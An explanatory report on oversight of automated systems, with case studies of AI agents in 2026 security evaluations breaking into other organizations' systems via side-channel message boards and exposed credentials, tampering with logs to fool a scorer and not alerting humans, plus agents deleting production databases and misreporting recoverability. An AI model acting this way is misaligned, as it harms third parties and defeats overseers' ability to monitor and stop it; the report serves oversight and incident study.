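# Oversight of automated systems that run outside normal review in organizations

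## What does it mean for an automated system to run outside normal review?

Most organizations of any size keep a list of the computer systems they depend on, record what happens on those systems, and assign someone to investigate anything odd. An automated system runs outside this normal review when at least one of these practices does not cover it. The system may be a script that copies files every night, an account that a contractor set up years ago, or an AI agent that an employee started last week. Usually someone set it up for a sensible reason, and the rest of the organization either never knew about it or has lost track of it.

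### Agents, environments and credentials

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a browser or another program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a working test for agents: the software must reach a language model, over the internet or on the same machine; run a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and have tools that act on its surroundings. The result of each action goes back to the model, which then produces the next action. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines pass this test, but the script has no installer, so a list of installed products will not include it. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task.

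Agents can run in production, in staging or in a sandbox. Production is the live systems and data on which an organization and its customers depend; for an online shop, it is the site that takes real orders and real money. A staging environment is a copy of a live system where developers try out changes before release, so the shop's staging site looks the same but ships nothing. A sandbox is meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, collects several definitions, and the more recent wording makes an exception for resources the software is authorized to use. Under that wording, a sandbox can have an authorized internet connection, so software inside it can reach the public internet without breaking out.

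What a system can access depends largely on the credentials it holds, not on any of these names. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. A database will generally accept a valid key from any machine, unless someone has set it up to check the machine too. A staging server with a production key on its disk therefore has live permission, meaning access that works on production systems whatever environment its holder runs in. This is how an agent working on a staging task was able to delete live data at the software company PocketOS in 2026. An agent on an employee's laptop may not need its own key. As Canale and Soulis point out, it acts with the user's privileges, so an agent that a payroll clerk starts can open whatever the clerk can.

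### Four layers of oversight

The question of whether anyone is watching a system combines four separate questions. Does the organization know the system exists (inventory)? Does anything record its activity (logging)? Does anything check that record (monitoring)? Does a person judge what the monitor flags and pass it to someone with the authority to act (human review with escalation)?

Published schemes divide the work in roughly this way, with some differences. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The identifiers show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one, so they do part of the job of an inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and the means to halt an agent as separate mechanisms. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, explains why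 logs should be kept separate from monitoring. Developers can design agents to produce detailed records of everything they do, which is more than most human workers leave behind. But the paper also observes that agents work at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring cannot match, so an organization can have a complete record that nobody has read.

An agent's work can also be monitored without a human ever reviewing it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that at the large AI companies, separate AI models read transcripts of agents' work and flag suspicious ones, and human reviewers then decide whether the activity is concerning and what to do. Later filters may discard a transcript that the monitor first flagged, so it never reaches a reviewer. This monitoring is also "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted. It may shorten a harmful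 episode or make it possible to repair the damage, but it cannot stop the first harmful action. The number of attacks a monitor flags is therefore incomplete without the delay before anyone notices, and GovAI asks companies to publish both.

A system can be inventoried and logged but still escape monitoring. In an invented example, a wholesaler has an agent that checks supplier invoices against deliveries and pays them. The IT department has the agent on its inventory, the agent logs every payment, and a monitor reads the logs on the production servers once an hour. A developer then moves the agent to a test server to try a new version, and leaves the payment key in place so that the trial is realistic. Over the next week the agent pays forty invoices twice. It logs all eighty payments, but the logs are on the test server's own disk, which the monitor does not read.

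Suppose the developer now connects the test server to the monitor. The next double payment raises an alert within the hour, but the alert goes to the mailbox of a project team that disbanded over the winter. Logging, monitoring and alerting all work, yet the wholesaler keeps losing money because nobody acts on the alert. An auditor who asked only whether the company logs its agents would have missed the problem at every stage, because the company does log them.

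### Four ways of falling outside review

The first way a system can run outside normal review is by being unapproved. Information systems researchers have studied this for years under the name shadow IT. Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, define it as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for their work, openly or secretly, without the organization's explicit approval or even its knowledge. A spreadsheet macro that an employee writes to automate a task counts if nobody approved it, but a personal phone that company policy allows does not. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, a review of 107 studies, use "shadow IT" only for covert systems and "business-managed IT" for those that a department runs openly and in alignment with the IT organization. On their definition, a system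 stops being shadow IT once the IT department identifies it. The wider definition suits questions of oversight better, because an unapproved tool does not get recorded or monitored just because a manager knows about it and tolerates it.

Unapproved agents fit the definition. Canale and Soulis argue that the scripts, scheduled jobs and helper programs an agent leaves behind are also unapproved systems, and sometimes agents themselves. In their model, such systems multiply exponentially once they reproduce faster than the organization retires them, though they present this as an argument under stated assumptions and have not measured the growth. In the most extreme case, no employee is involved. The evaluation organization METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*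 (2026), METR judged that agents inside four large AI developers could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust against countermeasures.

A system can also have full approval and still escape review because someone with authority has exempted it from the usual safeguards, as often happens in evaluations of AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models could carry out cyberattacks. To find the limit of their abilities, it has run some tests with the developers' safety filters off and with open internet access. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 such runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute knew the evaluation was running and kept good enough records for staff to reconstruct events afterwards. But it had no monitor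 built to watch the runs as they happened, so the activity went undetected for about three days, from 25 July until general security monitoring picked up strange network traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

AI developers can make similar exemptions when they use their own models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that develops it, and note that such a system may have different safeguards and permissions from the public version. They also acknowledge that much about how companies arrange this is not public.

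Other systems are forgotten. Somebody opens an account for a trial or builds a test server for a project, and it remains after the work ends. Klotz and colleagues describe this as more likely when one or a few employees build a system and document it poorly, so that its continued operation depends on them. When they change jobs, the system may keep running with all its old credentials. A forgotten system may still be in the inventory, under an entry from the year it was approved that names an owner who has since left. Oversight then fails at the last layer, because there is nobody to receive an alert.

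Finally, an organization may watch a system but record only part of what it does. A company might keep every exchange between its staff and a coding agent but have no record of the commands that a subagent ran on someone's laptop. Canale and Soulis built a tool that scans Windows computers for agents once an hour, and its results suggest where such gaps lie. In their tests, about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently, and the tool missed very short-lived agents and agents inside a Linux system running within Windows. Agents that run in the cloud leave no trace on the laptop. The tests covered only 12 synthetic agents on a single workstation, so the one-in-three rate can't be generalized to a real company.

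Side channels are routes for data or messages that nobody provided for that purpose. They open a further gap because separate records of single agents may not show what a group is doing together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Staff can easily mistake a busy, orderly, but partial log for a complete one, a risk that a missing log does not pose.

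### Weak visibility and live permission

The serious cases are systems that run outside review and also have live permissions. Neither condition is a serious problem by itself. A forgotten server with made-up data and no working keys only wastes electricity, and every system that does useful work in production has live permissions.

| | No live permission | Live permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Good visibility** | A monitored agent tries out website changes on invented customer records | A monitored agent issues refunds to real customers, and staff can halt it |
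| **Weak visibility** | A forgotten test server holds made-up data and no working keys | A forgotten test account still opens the customer database |

In the bottom right-hand cell, harm can start and continue because the system can reach something that matters and no one is positioned to notice. An organization can move a system out of that cell by monitoring it or removing its access, and removing access is often simpler. ASD called for both when it announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with international partners. It recommended strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, and told organizations to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

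The table is a simplification, because a powerful system can be unsafe even with good visibility. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and a reviewer who reads the transcript that afternoon will be too late to stop it. When an action is fast and hard to undo, limiting the system's permissions protects better than any monitoring after the fact.

A system's place in the table can also change. In the AISI evaluation, an agent with only an internet connection created several fake identities to use on the software platform GitHub, and it left behind accounts that later agents found and used. Nobody had issued it those credentials. The live systems belonged to other people, so an organization that checks only for keys to its own production systems will put some of its tests in the wrong column.

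### Why organizations have such systems

Speed is the most familiar reason employees use unofficial systems. Haag and Eckhardt give the example of an employee who uploads a file to a public storage service because applying for an official remote connection would take longer. In the review by Klotz and colleagues, 21% of the studies discuss a slow IT department as a cause of unofficial systems, and 41% discuss shortcomings in official systems. These percentages don't measure how common each cause is in practice. Agents strengthen the motive, since an employee who once had to find a tool can now have one built in an afternoon.

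Cost can lead departments to adopt unapproved tools and managers to tolerate them. In 19% of the same studies, departments expect their own solution to be cheaper than one from the IT organization. Managers may ignore open use of an unapproved tool because forcing everyone back to the official one would cost more than it gained.

Many of the exemptions exist for research. An evaluator who leaves the safety filters on learns more about the filters than about what the model could do without them. But an exemption granted for one generation of models can easily outlast the reasons for it. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools for their task, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

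Some organizations deliberately limit monitoring to protect staff privacy. A monitor that reads everything an agent does on an employee's computer also reads much of what the employee does. *Visibility into AI Agents* treats privacy as one of the main implications of its proposals, and Canale and Soulis designed a detector that never reads content. It detects that an agent is present and shows the user a notice to acknowledge. The organization can then add the agent to its inventory, but the agent's actions go unreviewed. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that drafts emails and a poor one for an agent that can move money.

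Ownership is also often unclear, so no one can tell who should approve a system or whether a rule exists. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026), a survey of educators and administrators, found that fewer than a third of educators knew of any policy on unapproved technology. Only three administrators reported a clear ban, thirteen described case-by-case treatment, and seven themselves recommended unapproved tools to educators, citing limited resources and gaps in governance. Schools and universities may be unusually lax, since earlier research in companies found that administrators actively prevented such use.

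Haag and Eckhardt propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stricter rules will backfire in some cases. Employees who turned to an unofficial tool because the official one got in their way will face a bigger obstacle after a ban, and may keep using the tool in secret. If the hypothesis holds, a ban could reduce the number of unapproved systems that managers know about while leaving the real number much the same.

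## How did AI models under test reach live systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI models from at least four developers broke into other organizations' live systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers had approved the tests and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's case is the best documented. It is also the most useful for understanding oversight, because staff saw signs of trouble three times before agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

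### Three warnings at OpenAI

The test at the center of the incident, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI described the setup in a technical report in August 2026. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted for its research systems. Many agents shared one credential for this service, which could connect to the internet.

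The problem began in training runs, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. The credential OpenAI had given them allowed this. By 26 May agents were also exploiting a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

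The second warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to the package service, when a security tool detected network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service to post messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents kept using the service for another week, until the load crashed it late on 4 July.

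OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but a plausible one is that hacking tests trigger alerts that look like real hacking. Responders who expect strange traffic during a test can correctly identify its source but mistakenly conclude that nothing is wrong.

On 5 July, a further alert led responders to discover that agents had administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and by the end of that day they had a new message board.

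This third response was fast, but the responders treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that rebuilding the service erased the old message board only as a side effect. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in late May and responders had identified it again only eight days earlier.

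### The break-in and its discovery

Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for help elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

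Early on 11 July, agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher who investigated the incident with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had cut the agents off by 13 July.

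In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. The outside investigators differed somewhat, concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

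The agents' written reasoning also shows how little an organization can rely on them to report one another. Many recognized that the attack went beyond their task, and a few refused to join it. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for attempts to warn a human and found none, though between three and six agents briefly considered it.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were involved only because they had also attacked its internal systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package service. Responders investigating this activity found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face on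 20 July.

Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. The alert came early enough to prevent these steps if someone had been able to halt the evaluation at once.

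### The monitors that were not running

Current models typically write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that reasoning along with the actions. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. A coverage figure for coding agents, like the one OpenAI had published in March 2026, could therefore be accurate without showing how closely anyone was watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

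The safety filters were deliberately turned off because they would have hidden what the models could do, which is the usual reason for disabling them. A monitor that only reads transcripts would not have interfered with the measurement, so the test did not require leaving it off. OpenAI says its monitoring had historically focused more on coding agents than on research workloads. The lack of a monitor looks more like a gap that nobody had got around to closing than a deliberate choice. OpenAI has since required monitoring for tool-using training and evaluations of its more capable models.

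OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began with the first leak of production data, early on 11 July, the page would have come before agents posted the 14 credentials to the board.

The estimate warrants some caution because OpenAI produced it after studying the incident in detail. OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitors in its retrospective analysis better at catching this kind of behavior, and it does not say how much the deployed system benefited from the same hindsight. It also gives no false alarm rate, so it is hard to know how many other pages the team would have received that week. Finally, a page helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening, and let the run continue.

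### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI hosted the investigators on its premises for six days in total, did not pay them, and gave them free use of its models for the analysis. Their experience shows how hard it can be to confirm that a set of records is complete. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later checked these against messages from the board and estimated that they contained only about 30% of the agents' activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger collection, which it had assembled with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board.

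To test the larger collection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the point in a transcript where an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages. They linked six more to an agent in the collection but not to a specific action, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that they had "a bit over 90%" of the activity. Because the sample was small, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would put the missing share anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The estimate also covers only activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July, so it excludes agents that never used the board.

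Most of the missing activity seems to have disappeared for mundane reasons, such as restarts that wiped part of an agent's history and transcripts that ended early. But in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agents had tampered with the log so that it showed something other than what they had run. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, which the agents' reasoning tied to fooling the automatic scorer. A more careful forgery would have been harder to find, and the investigators say they cannot rule one out. An organization that plans to reconstruct events from logs therefore needs to keep a copy that the agents cannot alter.

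Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response. The investigators saw one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt. They could establish a good deal about how the agents behaved, but OpenAI is the only source for the facts that matter most for oversight, including the sighting in late May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, and the claim about what a later monitor would have caught.

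### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It began the review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents, which involved six runs and the production systems of three organizations.

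All six incidents took place in, or in contact with, test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for evaluations. Each model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access without either company knowing, so the models did not need to break out of a sandbox.

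In the most serious incident, a model was supposed to attack an invented company that had the same name as a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, a model published malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

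Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. This rate is useful for describing Anthropic's archive, but it is not a sound estimate of the probability that an agent will misbehave. The denominator is too broad because the danger came from a particular faulty setup, and Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had it. If, for illustration, 3,000 runs had it, the rate among them would be one in 500. The count of six may also be too low, because it includes only the cases the review caught.

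The runs were also not independent. Four of the six used the same scenario and hit the same company, so Anthropic might have had only two affected runs if the scenario had used a different fictional name. The dependence was far stronger at OpenAI, where 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and more than 90% of them joined in. When one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, a rate per run is a poor guide to the size of the next incident.

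Finally, the rate depends on what the agents have to do and what they can reach. The models in these tests had instructions to break into something. An agent that processes invoices has no such instructions, but it may hold live permissions from the start and run for months. Even among cybersecurity tests, AISI's rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) was roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's. The two institutions counted different things in different environments, so the gap does not show that one set of models was more dangerous, and neither number can substitute for a rate measured in an organization's own setup.

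### Meta and Google

Meta said on 5 August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The cause resembled Anthropic's. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a security vulnerability in the other company's systems. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also changed those systems.

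Less is known about how the case came to light. Ticong (2026) reported in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta was still investigating in August and promised to publish more once it had established the facts. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about Meta's sandboxing, its ability to detect anomalies in real time, and how it authorizes reduced safeguards during an evaluation.

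Google later confirmed a similar case. Its Gemini model had gained access to three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, and ended each intrusion after determining that the systems belonged to a real company, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google had all relied on the same outside tester, so a single mistake could have caused all three cases, though the public accounts do not establish that one did. A developer that reviews only the test environments it built itself would miss a mistake in an outside tester's environment.

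### Failures to see and failures to act

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment** | OpenAI's own sandboxes, connected to a shared package service | Test environments of an outside partner, Irregular | Cybersecurity test with Irregular |
| **Live access available** | No direct internet access, but a shared service that had it; agents then found exposed credentials | Internet access that neither company knew about | Internet access through a configuration error |
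| **Monitor absent** | Monitors of agents' reasoning | Real-time monitoring of evaluation logs | Unclear |
| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security tool | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | Unclear |
| **Delay** | 8 days from the first breach to the alert that led OpenAI to investigate | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case | Unclear |

The delays in the table reflect two different kinds of failure. Anthropic's was a failure to notice incidents it had already recorded. Once staff searched the transcripts, they found the incidents within two days, but the earliest dated from April. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. Neither of the two affected organizations it had reached by the time it published had noticed the intrusion.

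OpenAI had failures of both kinds. Nothing was reading the agents' reasoning, so OpenAI could not see the new message board after 8 July or the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. But people did see something in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The alert came on 19 July, 8 days after the breach and nearly eight weeks after the late-May sighting.

A monitor would probably have greatly shortened Anthropic's delay. OpenAI would also have needed a rule about who must be told of an alert and who can stop a run. AISI's staff were slow to notice strange traffic, but they shut down every run within an hour of noticing it.

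Stopping the run on 27 June might only have delayed the break-in two weeks later. In early July, OpenAI interrupted its evaluations, erased the message board and closed the agents' known routes to the internet, but the agents were back online within about a day of the restart. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests suspended until someone understood why the agents were cooperating and what else they could reach.

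### Explanations, critics and the lawsuit

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. These factors explain the scale of the attack better than they explain the behavior behind it. The first note on the message board and the first use of the package service to reach the internet both came before the ExploitGym runs of late June. On 26 May, in an unrelated workload, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that out-of-bounds probing and serious unauthorized communication both increased as training went on.

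The company accepts some blame for its response. In its blog post, it says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it says only that they "could have".

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. That is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for the four runs against the company with the shared name. In each of those runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but never stopped because of it. Anthropic also points out that it found its incidents through a proactive review, whereas OpenAI's came to light during an attack. The review was voluntary, but it began only after OpenAI's disclosure, when the oldest of Anthropic's incidents had been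 in the records for about three months.

Early critics of OpenAI focused on how much it had disclosed. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called its first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives also pressed for details, and OpenAI promised them a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report a month later, and it answers many of the factual questions.

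It is harder to judge how independent the outside review was. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators could say whether they thought a redaction had removed something important. They state that none did, except where they note otherwise. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions. In late July, shortly before it agreed on the scope of the review with OpenAI, METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

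OpenAI has promised stronger sandboxes, more monitoring and better training, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's July repair supports their doubt, since it closed the routes that staff knew about and the agents found another.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The three warnings are directly relevant to that allegation. By 5 July, different groups of staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, coordinate through a side channel and take over an internal service. In its defense, OpenAI can point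 out that the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and that no group of agents was known to have attacked another company on its own initiative before. The case may depend largely on whether a court considers what the company as a whole knew, or what the people who could have stopped the tests knew.

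## Why do test and staging systems hold live permissions?

In ordinary software work, people often give a test system live permissions on purpose because someone needs them for a particular task, and the permissions stay in place after the task ends. In other cases, the test system was never fully separate from the live one. The AI developers whose models reached live systems in 2026 had not meant to give the models that access.

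### How live access gets into a test system

Whoever creates a token for a program has to choose its scope, meaning which systems the token can reach and what it can do there. Mistakes tend to leave tokens with too much access, because a token with too little fails at once and somebody fixes it. Nothing prompts anyone to review a token that works, even if it has far more access than it needs.

Sharing a credential also saves work. A small team may give the same database key to its live website, its nightly reports and its tests. The team then can't cancel the key for the tests without breaking the website, and the database's logs may not show which program used the key. OpenAI's agents similarly shared one credential for the package service.

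Testers also copy real data, because invented customer records tend to be too neat and lack the duplicate accounts and misspelled addresses that make software fail. Copying the live database is quick and makes the test more realistic, but it puts real names and identity numbers in a system with weaker defenses, where an intruder can get them without access to production.

Test systems can also hold live permissions through trust links, which are harder to see. An organization can set up its main accounts to accept an application from a test account, so that developers can try it on real mailboxes or files. Anyone who takes over the application in the test account can then use its permissions in the main one. The test account's password therefore also protects the real mailboxes, but the account's owners may still treat it as a test password.

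Some services need access to both staging and production. A backup system copies both environments, and a hosting company's control interface creates and deletes servers in both. A firewall between the two environments doesn't help much if a program in staging can use one of these services to act on production.

Finally, people rarely remove access. Someone who needs a new permission asks for it, but nobody in particular benefits from removing an old one, and doing so may break something that no one remembers. Permissions pile up as a result, which is why security audits look for old credentials.

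### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when he did not know whether he would get the data back. Railway, which hosted the database, soon published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

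The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, but the computer it was working on also held a token for live systems. If PocketOS had run the agent in a sandbox containing only the files for the task, it would not have found the token there.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage on which Railway keeps a database. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules prohibited this kind of action, but a written rule only works if the model follows it. As the agent later quoted it, the rule covered destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it would not have applied to a request to a hosting company.

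A control outside the model could have held every deletion until a person approved it. That would probably have worked here, because nobody had asked for a deletion. But the person would have had to read the request carefully, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits that gave no hint the volume was live.

The agent searched for a token it could use to carry out the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. A system that issues short-lived tokens on request and leaves none on the disk would have stopped the agent at this step.

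Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane says that they cannot and that each one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project, or a single environment within a project. The token in this case had access to the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the narrower options obvious.

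Railway is the better source on which tokens it offered, but its reply only partly answers Crane's complaint. Abdelwahab describes limits on where these tokens work but mentions none on what they can do there. If Crane needed to manage the live service's web addresses, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. He needed a token that could only change web addresses. Abdelwahab also mentions a separate method that gives outside applications more detailed permissions, but it is unclear whether it would have suited this job.

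It is also unclear why a deletion meant for staging affected production. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settles whether they did. If the environments did share it, even a token limited to staging might have destroyed live data, and PocketOS would have needed a separate volume for each environment.

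Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which programs use to send requests, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay works whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" to confirm would be much weaker, because an agent can type the word too. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

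The backups that Crane could see disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and he had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. A recent backup under a separate account, which the token could not reach, would have made the loss much less serious, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

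According to Abdelwahab, Railway had other copies off-site and later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery. PocketOS was therefore disrupted for some days but did not permanently lose its data. The founder's account can give a different impression because he published it before the recovery.

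An alert to a person would have come too late, since Crane says the deletion took only nine seconds.

Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume at once. Crane is the main source for the rest, including the staging task, the mismatch, the purpose of the token, the unrelated file and the nine seconds. The agent's reasons come from its answer when Crane later asked it to explain itself. A model's explanation after the event may not match what led to the action.

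### One database at Replit

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The agent already had access to the live data, so it did not have to find a token.

Lemkin had been building an app for nine days. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, he had not realized that the development version and the live app used the same database. When database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters, but the platform gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

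The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). The agent was wrong about what mattered most to him, which is another reason to be careful with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

Most of these details, including the warnings, the record counts and the agent's false statement, come only from Lemkin's account. But two days after Lemkin's post of 18 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable" and said "should never be possible". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces Masad's post.

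PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token let the agent act outside it. Lemkin's project at SaaStr had no boundary between staging and live systems. A search for stray tokens could have found the weakness at PocketOS, but not the one at SaaStr. Finding both requires starting from each live database and listing everything that can change or delete it.

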